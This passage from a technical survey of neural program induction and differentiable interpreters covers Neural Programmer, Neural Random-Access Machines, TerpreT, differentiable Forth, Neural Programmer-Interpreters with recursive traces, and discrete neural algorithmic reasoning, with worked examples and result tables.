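The programs for correctly answered questions were often sensible. For "which section is longest??" the model selected the row with the largest entry under "kilometers" and printed its name. Other programs contained unnecessary steps. Asked whether Cuba or Brazil had more silver medals, the model first selected the largest entry in the "nation" column, and the next operation overwrote that result. For the director appointed after Lee P. Brown, it selected Brown's row, moved to the next row, took the last selected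 row and printed the name. Neelakantan and colleagues pointed out that this works only if Brown appears once. If he had served two separate terms, the program would return whoever followed the second.

### Registers, pointers and circuits

Neural Random-Access Machines apply the same idea at a lower level. Ordinary programs rely on pointers, which are numbers that give addresses in memory. Reading what is stored at a pointer's address is called dereferencing. In a linked list, each item can be a pair of neighbouring cells, the first containing the address of the next item and the second containing a value. Suppose the list starts at cell 7, cell 7 contains 3 and cell 4 contains 6. To find the second value, a program reads cell 7 to get 3, adds 1 to get 4, then reads cell 4 to get 6. Kurach and colleagues thought a Neural Turing Machine was unlikely to learn such tasks because it has no natural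 way to store a pointer to a fixed location.

Their machine has a memory of M cells and a few registers, which hold values in current use. Each cell or register represents a whole number from 0 to M−1, which can also serve as an address. To make this trainable, the machine stores a probability for every possible number in each cell and register. If a pointer is equally likely to be 3 or 7, and those cells contain 12 and 3, reading it gives 12 or 3 with probability one half each. Averaging the values would give 7.5, which is not a valid address.

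The machine has 14 modules, including reading, writing, adding, subtracting, comparing and producing the constants 0, 1 and 2. At each step the controller wires them into a circuit. The inputs to each module are weighted averages of the probabilities in the registers and in the outputs of earlier modules. The controller then chooses, again by weights, which results to store in the registers for the next step. For a module m with uncertain inputs A and B, the probability of the output c is

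P(m(A, B) = c) = Σ P(A = a) P(B = b), summing over all pairs a, b for which m(a, b) = c

This formula treats the two inputs as independent, even when they come from the same register. Suppose a register is equally likely to contain 4 or 5, and the machine subtracts it from itself. The answer should always be 0, but the formula gives 0 a probability of only one half, and gives 1 and −1 (which wraps round to M−1) a probability of one quarter each. Soft execution can therefore assign probability to outcomes that no hard execution would produce.

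The controller receives only the probability that each register's value is 0. This keeps the number of trainable weights the same for any memory size and forces the controller to use the modules instead of solving the problem itself. After each step, the controller also outputs a probability of stopping, so the machine can run longer on longer inputs.

### What the random-access machine learned

Kurach and colleagues trained the machine on ten tasks using only input-output examples. They used a curriculum and, early in training, rewarded the controller for spreading its weights across choices so that it would not settle on one too soon.

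| Task | Largest training input | Training error | Larger inputs | Discretised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an array element | 20 | 0 | no errors up to 50 | same outputs |
| Add 1 to every element | 15 | 0 | no errors up to 50 | same outputs |
| Copy an array | 15 | 0 | no errors up to 50 | same outputs |
| Reverse an array | 15 | 0 | no errors up to 50 | same outputs |
| Swap two elements | 20 | 0 | no errors up to 50 | same outputs |
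| Rearrange an array in a given order | 6 | 0 | almost perfect | same outputs |
| Find the k-th item in a linked list | 10 | 0 | low error | at least 70% error |
| Search a linked list for a value | 6 | 0 | weak | at least 70% error |
| Merge two sorted arrays | 10 | 1% | weak | at least 70% error |
| Follow a path down a binary tree | 10 | 0.3% | low error | at least 70% error |

The first five tasks were easy to train, while the rest needed an extensive search for good settings. Even with the best settings and noise added to the gradients, only about 11% of random initialisations reached zero error on the hard tasks. Neural Programmer, also trained with gradient noise, fully solved the one-column questions in only 9 of 216 runs across 72 combinations of settings.

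Kurach and colleagues also ran discretised versions of the trained machines, in which each register and memory cell held a single whole number. These versions need far less computation, because a soft read takes about M² multiplications while a hard read is a single lookup.

Kurach and colleagues had expected the trained machines to make nearly hard choices, because uncertainty in the intermediate values would spread to the output and increase the loss. This seems to have happened on six of the ten tasks. But on the two linked-list tasks, the soft machine had no training error while the discretised one was wrong at least 70% of the time. So blending probabilities instead of values did not remove the gap between the soft and discretised machines. The researchers suggested reducing the gap by penalising uncertain register and memory values late in training.

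For the copy task, Kurach and colleagues published the state of a small discretised machine at every step. Its first memory cell contained 6, the address where the copy should begin, and the next five cells contained the array. The machine first stored the distance between the array and its copy, 6 − 1 = 5, in a register. After that, it used the same circuit at every step to read the current cell, write its value five cells further on and update the position. The position advanced only on every second step, so the machine wrote each value twice, which wasted steps but did not affect the result. They established by examining the circuits that the programs for copying and for adding 1 work on arrays of any length, given enough memory and steps. The copy program that Graves and colleagues inferred from a Neural Turing Machine's memory plots had no such guarantee.

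### Whether the operations explain the answer

Neural Programmer's list of operations shows how it got from the table to its answer. A reader might also assume that the model selected those operations because of what the question meant. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues tested this assumption in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018). They trained their own copy of the model, which scored 33.5% on the development questions, and measured how much each word in a question contributed to each selection.

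Their method, called integrated gradients, compares the real question with an empty one. Let F be the probability that the model gives to a selected operation. The method moves gradually from the empty question x′ to the real question x and measures the slope of F along the way:

contribution of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of F with respect to xᵢ

The contributions add up to the difference between F for the real question and F for the empty one. A word with a large contribution therefore pushed the model towards that operation.

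Some of these words made sense, such as "most" for selecting the largest entry, but others did not. "Many" contributed to selecting the previous row, "not" to selecting the next or last row, and "at" to selecting the next row in the question "what ethnicity is at the top?" Mudrakarta and colleagues then added phrases containing such words to the questions without changing their meaning. Adding "in not a lot of words" at the end reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 10.0%. Four phrases of this kind together reduced it to 3.3%, presumably because a question counted as wrong if any of the phrases made the model fail. Two phrases without such words, "please answer" and "do you know", together reduced accuracy only to 27.1%, so the words themselves mattered.

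Deleting common words such as "the", "at" and "in" lowered accuracy less, to 28.5%. The model also relied too much on the table. Given an empty question, it still selected a program, and on average about 37% of the operations it selected for real questions matched that default program. For tables of medal counts, the default program left out the last row before finding the largest entry. This is useful if the last row contains totals, but the model based the choice on column names such as "gold" and "bronze", so it could leave out a country when there was no row of totals.

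The clearest case was the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?" A correct program would find the largest number in the "gold" column. Instead, the word "gold" made Neural Programmer more likely to choose the "first" operation, and it selected the first row and printed the nation. The answer was correct only because the table was already sorted by gold medals.

To find out how often the model depended on such coincidences, Mudrakarta and colleagues tested it on altered tables. Pasupat and Liang (2016) had developed these in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* to detect programs that give the right answer for the wrong reason. One of their questions asks where an athlete's last first-place finish occurred. The answer is Thailand, but a program that finds the longest recorded time also returns Thailand, because that race happened to be held there. Using their own query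 language, Pasupat and Liang found an average of about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer. For the questions where they had written a correct program, only about 3,000 on average were equivalent to it. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right program.

To make the altered tables, Pasupat and Liang drew new entries for each column from the entries already in it, and online workers answered the questions again. Neural Programmer's accuracy on these tables was 23%, which is only a rough measure of how often it had been right by coincidence. Some of the workers' answers were wrong, which would make the model look worse. But columns that were sorted in the original table stayed sorted, so the program that took the first row of the medal table would still give the right answer, and testing on the altered tables would not reveal its error.

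Still, the visible operations made the medal error easy to state. Anyone who knows what "first" means can see that it is the wrong operation for a question about "most", and can confirm this by shuffling the rows. Mudrakarta and colleagues also studied a network that answers questions about photographs and has no such operations. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the bricks on a building were, but gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. The researchers could show that the network ignored an important word, but they could not point to a faulty operation. They suggested showing users of a question-answering system which operations it had matched to their words, to help them decide whether to trust the answer.

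Knowing which operations the controller selected still does not explain why it selected them. The contribution scores give part of the reason, such as the influence of "gold" on "first", but they don't give a rule for predicting what the model will select for the next question. The selection depends on the weights of the question network and the selector, and each new question can produce a different program. The small copying machine of Kurach and colleagues is much easier to check. Once discretised, its controller receives only whether each of four registers contains zero, so there are 16 possible inputs, and someone could list the circuit it selects for each.

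## Program text as a trainable parameter

Most neural controllers are harder to check than the small copying machine's, so in 2016 several groups removed the controller and trained the program text itself. Gaunt and colleagues did this partly because people can read, debug and edit source code. They also argued that common procedures are short when written in a programming language, so a learner that searches among short programs may be more likely to find one that works on new inputs. They did not expect this second advantage to extend to tasks such as classifying images, for which programming languages were not designed.

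A person writes the interpreter, which stays fixed during training. The program text consists of slots, such as "the instruction on line 3" or "the first argument on line 3", and each slot has a trainable probability for every option it could contain. Choosing one option for each slot after training gives ordinary code.

### A rule table as a program

TerpreT is a small language for describing interpreters of this kind. Param(N) declares a slot in the program text that can take any of N values, and Var(N) declares an intermediate value of the computation. All training examples share the same Params, but each has its own Vars. Every variable has a limited range and every loop a fixed maximum length, so software can unroll the computation into a finite network of operations.

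Gaunt and colleagues illustrate the language with a toy automaton. It has a tape of five cells, each containing 0 or 1. The first two cells are the input, and a rule table determines each later cell from the two before it. Slightly simplified, the description is:

```
ruleTable = Param(2)[2, 2]
tape      = Var(2)[5]
for t = 1, 2, 3:
    tape[t+1] = ruleTable[tape[t-1], tape[t]]
```

The whole program is the four entries of the table, so there are only sixteen possible programs. Suppose that partway through training the entries have these probabilities:

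| Previous two cells | Probability of writing 1 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 |

If the input is 1, 0, the third cell is 1 with probability 0.7. The fourth cell depends on the second, which is 0, and the third, which is uncertain. The interpreter looks up both possibilities and weights them:

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48

The same calculation over four possible pairs gives the fifth cell a 0.51 probability of being 1. At each step the interpreter passes on only a marginal distribution, the list of probabilities for one variable by itself. If the training example requires a 1 in the last cell, the loss is −log 0.51, or about 0.68, and gradient descent adjusts the table to reduce it.

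Rounding the table at this point would give 0, 1, 1, 0, which means "write 1 if the previous two cells differ". This code is readable but wrong. It produces the tape 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, although the soft version assigned slightly more than half its probability to a final 1. Changing the table's last entry to 1 would correct it.

### What the marginals leave out

Like the random-access machine, the interpreter treats uncertain values as independent, even though the fourth cell of the tape depends on the third. Suppose the table is 0, 1, ?, 0, where the entry for the pair 1, 0 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The tape is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 if that entry is 0 and 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 if it is 1, so the final cell is 0 in both cases.

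The soft interpreter nevertheless gives a final 1 a probability of 0.375. It records that the third and fourth cells are each 1 half the time, but not that they are always equal. It therefore gives a probability of a quarter to each of the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which neither program can produce and which lead to a 1.

This error is harmless here. If the undecided entry is 1 with probability q, the false probability is q(1 − q)(1 + q), which is zero when q is 0 or 1. So if the required output is 0, training pushes q towards 0 or 1, and either value gives a correct program. Gaunt and colleagues used a chain of parity constraints to prove that in other problems the same approximation leaves training stuck between programs.

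Keeping the joint probabilities of several variables would reduce the error but require more computation. Gaunt and colleagues point out that keeping them for all variables together amounts to trying every program in turn.

### Branches and a soft instruction pointer

The automaton always performs the same sequence of steps. To learn programs with loops and branches, Gaunt and colleagues designed the Basic Block model, based on the intermediate code that compilers produce before machine instructions. It has a few registers, a memory and an instruction pointer, which holds the number of the block to run next. Each block applies one of nine instructions to two input registers and puts any result in an output register. The block then tests a register and moves the pointer to its "then" block if the value is above zero, or to its "else" block if not.

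Blocks with branches can directly express the pattern that the random-access machines of Kurach and colleagues usually learned, in which one circuit sets up a loop and another repeats as its body. For example, this program subtracts 1 from every number in a list that ends with a 0:

| Block | Instruction | Then | Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the cell at address r0 into r1 (test r1) | 2 | stop |
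| 2 | subtract 1 from r1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | write r1 to the cell at address r0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | add 1 to r0 | 1 | 1 |

Training has to fill in every part of such a table. Two registers and eight blocks are enough to look up an item in a linked list. At that size, each block has 9 × 2⁴ × 9² = 11,664 possible settings, so there are more than 10³² possible programs.

Until training has settled the destinations, the instruction pointer is itself a probability distribution, and the interpreter runs several blocks at once. Suppose the "then" destination of block 1 is still undecided, with probability 0.6 for block 2 and 0.4 for block 4. The address in r0 is 3 and the value in r1 is 7. The interpreter runs both blocks and averages the results:

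| | If block 2 runs (0.6) | If block 4 runs (0.4) | What the soft interpreter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | 3 | 4 | 3 with probability 0.6, 4 with 0.4 |
| r1 | 6 | 7 | 6 with probability 0.6, 7 with 0.4 |
| Next block | 3 | 1 | 3 with probability 0.6, 1 with 0.4 |

In a real run that reaches block 3, r0 is always 3 and r1 is always 6, so the program writes 6 to cell 3. The soft interpreter should do this with probability 0.6. But it no longer has a record of which values belong together, so the correct write gets only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Writes to cell 4, which shouldn't happen at this point, get 0.24. One undecided jump has blurred both registers, the memory and the pointer, and later steps start from those blurred values.

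### Starting from a program that works

Finding a program from random initial probabilities is therefore hard. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by starting with a correct program and training it to run faster. The paper's machine resembles the Basic Block model, but its pointer moves to the next line unless a jump instruction sends it elsewhere.

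Their compiler turns each line of a program into one row in each of four weight tables, which specify the instruction, its two arguments and the output register. This needs no training, and the resulting model reproduces the program exactly. In principle, the compiler can handle any program that runs on an ordinary computer, once someone rewrites it using the machine's eleven instructions.

But an exact copy can't be trained, because its softmax weights are so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients are tiny. The slope of a softmax weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.09 when p is 0.9 to about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. Bunel and colleagues therefore softened the compiled program, keeping the correct choice most probable on each line while giving the alternatives some weight. The loss penalised wrong output, failure to halt before a time limit, each extra step,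 and stopping while the output was still wrong.

They gave most tasks some regularity that a general program would not exploit. For example, a general program that finds the k-th item in a linked list has to follow the pointers one by one. If the items are always in order in memory, a faster program can calculate the address directly. The results below are from 100 training runs per task. A run succeeded if it found a faster program that was correct on all test cases with the same regularity.

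| Task | What the program could exploit | Steps at start | Best learned | Best designed by hand | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an array element | always the same position | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37% |
| Swap two elements | always the same positions | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27% |
| Add 1 to every element | fixed length, equal elements | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% |
| Find the k-th item in a linked list | items in order in memory | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% |
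| Add two numbers | starting program adds 1 repeatedly | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% |
| Sort an array | only the start is unsorted | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% |

The programs for looking up and swapping elements were fully discrete, so Bunel and colleagues could convert them back into code. Training also replaced the repeated additions of 1 with a method whose running time doesn't depend on the numbers. Some of the linked-list programs worked for any k, while others used soft jumps to treat the values of k in the training data as separate cases.

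The learned program for adding 1 to every element was faster than the best one Bunel and colleagues could write, because it wrote to several memory cells at once, which only a soft machine can do. It put a probability of about 0.9 on the correct output, which they counted as correct, but no discrete program would be as fast. Because training rewarded speed, it produced a program that relied on the relaxation.

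Bunel and colleagues found that gradient descent left useless instructions in all but the simplest programs. For more complicated programs, it found only solutions close to the starting program. They suggested combining gradient descent with methods that search more widely.

### Ideas from functional programming

Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters*, went back to learning from random initial values but changed the language. They started with an assembly language, in which each line has one simple instruction and loops are built from jumps. They then added four features common in functional languages, each of which reduces the number of things that can be uncertain at once.

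The first was automatic memory allocation. In their early version, a pointer marked the next free memory cell and moved forward whenever the program stored something. Suppose each of two instructions has a probability of one half of storing a value. After both, the pointer may have moved by zero, one or two cells, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the first cell may hold either value or nothing. Feser and colleagues instead reserved one cell for each time step, whether or not the program used it, so the results of different instructions never mix in the same cell.

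They also replaced jumps with built-in loops. In the simplest version, the program runs the same few instructions on each item in a list. Another version offers combinators, ready-made patterns for processing lists. One applies an operation to every item, another combines two lists item by item, and a third updates a running result with each item. Training only involves choosing a pattern and filling in the operation, and the instruction pointer is never uncertain.

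The remaining two features concern registers. With immutable registers, each instruction writes to its own new register, so the program can't overwrite its input or an earlier result. With typed registers, numbers, pointers and true-or-false values are stored separately, so an instruction can't, for example, add 1 to a pointer. Feser and colleagues first tried penalizing type errors in the loss, which had no effect, but making the errors impossible helped.

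For each task they made 300 training runs, each with five examples. A run counted as successful only if the discretised program was correct on those examples and on 25 new ones. On three simple list tasks the success rates were:

| Language | Length of a list | Reverse a list | Sum a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly with jumps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jumps, fixed memory cells | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Built-in loop, fixed memory cells | 16% | 86% | 33% |
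| Combinators, fixed memory cells | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Combinators, typed registers | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Combinators, immutable registers | 100% | 46% | 88% |
| Combinators, both kinds of register | 100% | 48% | 92% |

Built-in loops made the largest difference, since no run succeeded without them. Fixed memory cells made no difference here but helped with programs that had no loops, such as making a list of several copies of a number.

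How much the other features helped depended on the size of the program. When Feser and colleagues allowed a few more instructions than the tasks needed, the number of possible programs rose from about 10⁷ to 10²⁰. With combinators and immutable registers but no types, only 0.7% of runs then learned to find the length of a list. Adding typed registers raised this to 96%. Immutability could even be a disadvantage. A simple way to find the second-to-last item is to overwrite a register while going through the list. With the plain loop, 23% of runs learned this task, and with the full functional language none did.

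Most of the harder tasks remained difficult. The full language found the largest number in a list in 2% of runs, and never learned to check whether every number exceeded a given value. A conventional search program solved ten of the thirteen list tasks, usually within milliseconds. For looking up the item at position k, the full language succeeded in three runs out of 300. One of the resulting programs, without three lines that didn't affect the output, amounts to:

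```
result = first item
for each item and its position:
    match = (position equals k)
    if match: result = item
return result
```

A person can check the code by reading it, and it works for lists of any length. Almost every run that fitted all five training examples also passed the 25 tests. Both results support the idea that source code helps with generalisation. Feser and colleagues also trained simplified random-access machines, which have a neural controller, to find the length of a list. With fewer than 50 training examples, these machines succeeded only when they had exactly the operations they needed.

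### Learning the primitives as well

In all of these systems, a person chooses the primitives. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns its own primitives. This system, the Neural Language Interpreter, has a vocabulary of 512 tokens that have no meaning before training. One network, the inductor, reads a few input-output examples and proposes a program, a short list of tokens. A second network, the interpreter, applies the tokens to the input one at a time, using the result of each step as the input to the next. A skip token leaves the result unchanged, so programs can vary in length.

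The two networks train together on examples alone. Gumbel-Softmax keeps the tokens and the intermediate results close to discrete, and a small penalty on the number of different tokens encourages reuse.

When it receives a new task, the system treats the inductor's program as a first guess. It makes 1,024 or more randomly altered copies and adjusts each with 100 steps of gradient descent to reproduce the task's examples, keeping the weights of both networks fixed. This resembles the training of a TerpreT program, but it starts from an informed guess and uses a learned interpreter.

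Macfarlane and colleagues tested the system on three tasks with sequences of 20 numbers. In the first, they trained it to shift a sequence left by one to five places and tested it on shifts of six to ten. In the second, they trained it on shifts of seven to nine places and tested it on shifts of one to three. In the third, they trained it on more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a sequence or adding 2 to every number, and tested it on combinations of them.

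They compared it with a transformer that reads the examples and answers directly, and with latent program networks, which also search for a program at test time. The standard latent program network represents a program as a single continuous vector. Its discrete version uses tokens, but doesn't apply them one by one. All the methods scored at least 95% on tasks like those in training. On the new tasks they scored:

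| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer reading the examples | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Latent program network, gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| Discrete latent program network, gradient search | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, first guess | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, random sampling | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

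The inductor alone does no better than the other methods, so the system needs gradient search to generalise. But search isn't enough by itself, since both latent program networks also used it. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed the step-by-step execution, or stopped either the programs or the intermediate results from being discrete, accuracy on the new tasks fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

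They also tested it on DeepCoder, a set of tasks that combine standard list operations such as sorting and filtering. It was competitive with systems that had seen the correct programs during training. It did better than the latent program network on longer programs, but worse when familiar operations appeared in an unfamiliar order.

The learned language is only partly readable. In the shift task, Macfarlane and colleagues worked out that token 231 shifts a sequence by one place and token 476 by two. The system wrote a shift of five places as 231 476 476. For a shift of eight places, which was not in its training data, it used 231 four times and 476 twice, which also adds up correctly.

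But people have to work out what each token means by observing what it does. In TerpreT, "add" has a written definition, whereas the meaning of token 231 is whatever the interpreter's weights do with it, and it may behave differently on sequences that weren't tested. The answers also come from the soft program that the search produces, because Macfarlane and colleagues wanted to avoid losing any accuracy by discretising it, so a printed list of tokens only approximates the program that ran. The language has no branches and no operations with adjustable arguments, such as "add k", both of which Feser and colleagues' language had in 2016.

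## Supplying part of the program: Forth sketches and execution traces

None of Feser and colleagues' runs on simple list tasks succeeded without built-in loops. If a prewritten loop helps a learner, a person could also write every other part of the program they already know and leave the rest to gradient descent. Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues tried this in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (2017), using sketches, which are partial programs with slots for training to fill. They took the idea from work on constraint solvers. Other researchers gave the learner complete execution traces and trained it to imitate every step.

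### A Forth machine with soft state

Forth is a programming language whose commands, called words, act on a stack. For example, "2 3 +" puts 2 on the stack, puts 3 on top of it, then replaces both with 5. Bošnjak and colleagues chose Forth because it has loops and functions but runs on a very simple machine. The machine has a data stack for the numbers in use and a return stack, which records where to continue after a function call and can also hold numbers temporarily. It has a heap for other storage and a program counter that marks the current word.

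In the soft version, the pointer to the top of each stack is a weighting over memory cells, and the machine reads and writes through it much as a Neural Turing Machine does. The program counter c is a weighting over the words of the program. At each step the machine runs every word on the current state and blends the results:

Sₙ₊₁ = Σᵢ cᵢ wᵢ(Sₙ)

Here Sₙ is the whole state of the machine after n steps, and wᵢ(Sₙ) is the state that word i would produce from it. If every weighting is one-hot and there are no slots, the machine runs ordinary Forth.

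Suppose c gives half its weight to a word that pushes a 5 and half to a word that does nothing. The stack pointer then has half its weight on the new cell, and that cell holds the 5 with half weight. Reading the top of the stack therefore returns the 5 with only a quarter of the full weight. Like the soft interpreter in TerpreT, the machine blends each part of its state separately, so the correlations between the parts are lost.

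A slot is a small neural network that takes the place of a word. Its encoder reads the parts of the state that the programmer lists, such as the top two numbers on the data stack. Its decoder then changes the state by choosing among listed words, rearranging listed items or writing new values directly. Training uses only input-output examples, and the loss compares the final data stack and its pointer with the correct ones.

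### A bubble sort with one decision missing

Bubble sort goes through a list, swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until the list is sorted. Bošnjak and colleagues wrote two sketches of it. In ordinary pseudocode, the one called COMPARE amounts to:

```
sort(list of n numbers):
    repeat n - 1 times:
        bubble(n - 1)

bubble(k):
    if k is not 0:
        SLOT: look at the top two numbers, then swap them or leave them
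        move the top number to the return stack
        bubble(k - 1)
        move that number back
```

A correct slot always leaves the smaller number on top. With the top of the stack on the right, one pass over 2, 4, 2, 7 goes as follows:

| Data stack | Slot's decision | Moved to the return stack |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 2, 7 | swap 2 and 7 | 2 |
| 2, 4, 7 | swap 4 and 7 | 4 |
| 2, 7 | swap 2 and 7 | 2 |
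| 7 | none, because k is 0 | nothing |

The function then moves the three numbers back, last one first, which gives 7, 2, 4, 2. The next pass gives 7, 4, 2, 2.

So a person wrote both loops, the stopping condition and all the movement through the list, and the model only had to learn when to swap two numbers. The PERMUTE sketch leaves slightly more to learn. Its slot takes the same two numbers as input but can put them and the counter k in any order. A correct slot uses two of the six possible orders, depending on which number is smaller.

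The training set contained 256 random sequences. The test set had only 32, because the machine was so slow to run. For comparison, Bošnjak and colleagues trained a sequence-to-sequence network, an LSTM that reads the whole input and then writes the output. On sequences of 64 digits, the share of positions with the correct digit was:

| | Trained on length 2 | Trained on length 3 | Trained on length 4 |
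|---|---|---|---|
| COMPARE sketch | 100% | 100% | 20.65% |
| PERMUTE sketch | 100% | 100% | 7.81% |
| Sequence-to-sequence network | 13.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% |

Both sketches failed when trained on lists of four numbers, although sorting these requires no new kind of decision. Bošnjak and colleagues attributed the failure to the length of the computation. Even after they merged runs of Forth words without branches into single steps, sorting four numbers took 120 machine states. Backpropagating through that many states made training unstable, so the slots never learned the correct behaviour.

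COMPARE did better than PERMUTE, probably because its slot can't disturb the counter. PERMUTE sometimes failed to learn to produce output of the right length. Anyone using such a sketch therefore has to supply most of the program and also choose training examples that are short enough.

### Addition and word problems

Addition takes fewer steps, and training was more reliable. The sketches go through two numbers one column at a time and stop when no digits are left. The slots have to turn two digits and a carry into a new digit and a new carry. In the CHOOSE sketch, one slot selects the carry and another selects the digit, while in MANIPULATE a single slot writes both to the stack.

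After training on one-digit numbers, CHOOSE got every digit right on 32-digit numbers, and MANIPULATE got 99.49% right. Both reached 100% after training on two-digit or four-digit numbers. After training on four-digit numbers, the sequence-to-sequence network got 99.8% of the digits right on numbers of that length, but only 13.3% on 32-digit numbers.

Bošnjak and colleagues also connected the machine to a network that reads text, and trained the two together on arithmetic word problems. In a typical problem, a florist has 50 roses, sells 15, then picks 21 more. The sketch has four slots, which put up to three numbers in order, choose the first operation, decide whether to swap the result with the remaining number, and choose the second operation. This gives 6 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 192 combinations, and the model has to choose one based on the text.

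The system answered 96.0% of 200 test questions correctly, only two questions more than a sequence-to-sequence network that predicted equations (95.0%). With additional generated data, that network reached 98.5%. But the sketch learned from final answers alone, whereas the other systems needed the equation for every training question.

### Learning from complete traces

When a network is trained only on final answers, the training data doesn't show which of its many steps went wrong. Reed and de Freitas (2015) avoided this problem in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* by training the network on the correct choice at every step.

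The Neural Programmer-Interpreter is an LSTM that runs a program by calling other programs. At each step it receives the current program's vector and arguments, along with a limited view of its surroundings, such as the digits under four pointers on a scratch pad. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that program, and the probability that the current program has finished. When one program calls another, the machine saves the LSTM's state, starts the new program from a blank state, and restores the saved state when the call ends.

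To add 96 and 125, for example, the machine starts at the right-hand column, where 6 + 5 = 11. The trace for this column is:

```
ADD
    ADD1
        write 1 in the output row
        CARRY
            move the carry pointer left
            write 1 in the carry row
            move the carry pointer right
    LSHIFT
        move all four pointers left
```

Training maximises the probability of the whole trace. The loss at each step is

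−log P(next program) − log P(arguments) − log P(stop or continue)

where each probability is the one that the network gives to the choice in the trace. The machine therefore doesn't have to run a blend of programs during training. It follows the trace, and the LSTM learns an ordinary classification at each step. This removes the need to relax the machine, but somebody must already have a working program to produce the traces.

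Reed and de Freitas trained the machine on 1,216 traces of bubble sort, with lists of 2 to 20 digits. It could sort lists of up to about 60 digits, while a sequence-to-sequence network trained on the same number of examples failed beyond 25. On lists longer than about 60 digits, the machine's pointers took the wrong number of steps when sweeping across the list, which suggested that counting was the problem. The traces also reduced the data needed. The machine sorted lists of 20 digits almost perfectly after eight examples, while the sequence-to-sequence network needed more than 250.

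For addition, the machine trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and was correct at every length tested, up to 3,000 digits. Much of this result seems to come from arranging the problem so that each step needs only nearby digits. When Reed and de Freitas lined up the digits for a sequence-to-sequence network and had it write each output digit immediately, the network generalised to just over 2,000 digits without any traces, though with twice as many examples.

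### Recursion and a proof for every length

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) removed the dependence on counting by changing the traces. In the original addition trace, ADD handles the columns in a loop, and the LSTM carries its state from one column to the next. In the new trace, ADD handles one column, moves the pointers left, and then calls itself. Each call starts from a blank state, so the LSTM can't learn anything that depends on how many columns it has already processed.

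The network's design stayed the same, but its accuracy changed a great deal. These results are from 30 random problems at each size:

| Task and training data | Test size | Original traces | Recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 100 traces of length 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| | 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort, 4 traces of length 5 | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
| | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Ordering a graph's nodes, 1 trace with 5 nodes | 5 | 6.7% | 100% |
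| | 70 | 0% | 100% |

For bubble sort, all three loops had to be made recursive. When only the outermost loop was recursive, accuracy was 23% on inputs of length 3 and zero on inputs of length 8.

Recursion also made it possible to prove that a trained network is correct on inputs of any size. Let V be the set of all sequences of observations that can occur within one function call on a valid problem. Let P be the correct program and M the trained network. Cai and colleagues had to establish that

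for every i in V, M(i) = P(i)

which means that the network always takes the same next step as the correct program. In the original version V is infinite, because a longer number produces a longer sequence within a single call. In the recursive version each call to ADD depends on only two neighbouring columns, so V is finite and a computer can test every case. If the network handles every possible pair of columns correctly and makes the next call at the right moment, it adds numbers of any length correctly.

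For addition, 20,181 test problems covered every case, and a network trained on 200 traces solved them all. Covering every case took 73 graphs for graph ordering, and one list of ten numbers each for quicksort and bubble sort.

The proof assumes that the correct program and the hand-written operations for moving pointers and writing digits work as intended, and that V, which Cai and colleagues worked out by reasoning about each program, contains every case. The addition proof also assumes two numbers of equal length without leading zeros, although they say it would be easy to extend. The bubble-sort proof covers only a variant in which the network is told which of two numbers is larger. Each proof applies to one trained network, so it doesn't guarantee that another training run will succeed.

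The method is also limited to small sets of observations. If the digits were photographs of handwriting, V could be infinite. Even for quicksort, an earlier version worked just as well in practice, but Cai and colleagues had to simplify it because its cases were too hard to list.

### Discrete states in later networks

Later work on imitating algorithms often uses graph neural networks, in which each node of a graph updates its state from its neighbours' messages. The standard training data include records of the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. Unlike the traces of Reed and de Freitas, these hints don't determine what the network does; its internal state can carry other information from step to step.

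In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained a standard network to imitate insertion sort on lists of 16 numbers. They found that it made little use of its hints and had learned some other way to sort. When they decoded its internal state after each step, half of 64 test lists were already fully sorted by step 4, whereas insertion sort did not finish any of them before step 14.

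*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) prevented such shortcuts by forcing every node and edge into one of a few discrete states after each step. Training uses Gumbel-Softmax, and the final network makes discrete choices. Each node attends to exactly one neighbour. Numbers such as edge lengths are kept separate from these states, and the network can only compare, move, add or increment them.

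Trained with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, this network was perfect on six graph algorithms when tested on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On breadth-first search at that size, a standard network got 98.5% of the nodes right but solved no whole graph correctly. Removing the discrete states reduced the new network's performance to the level of standard networks. Each node's next state depends on a finite number of possibilities, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could also check every transition and guarantee correctness on graphs of any size.

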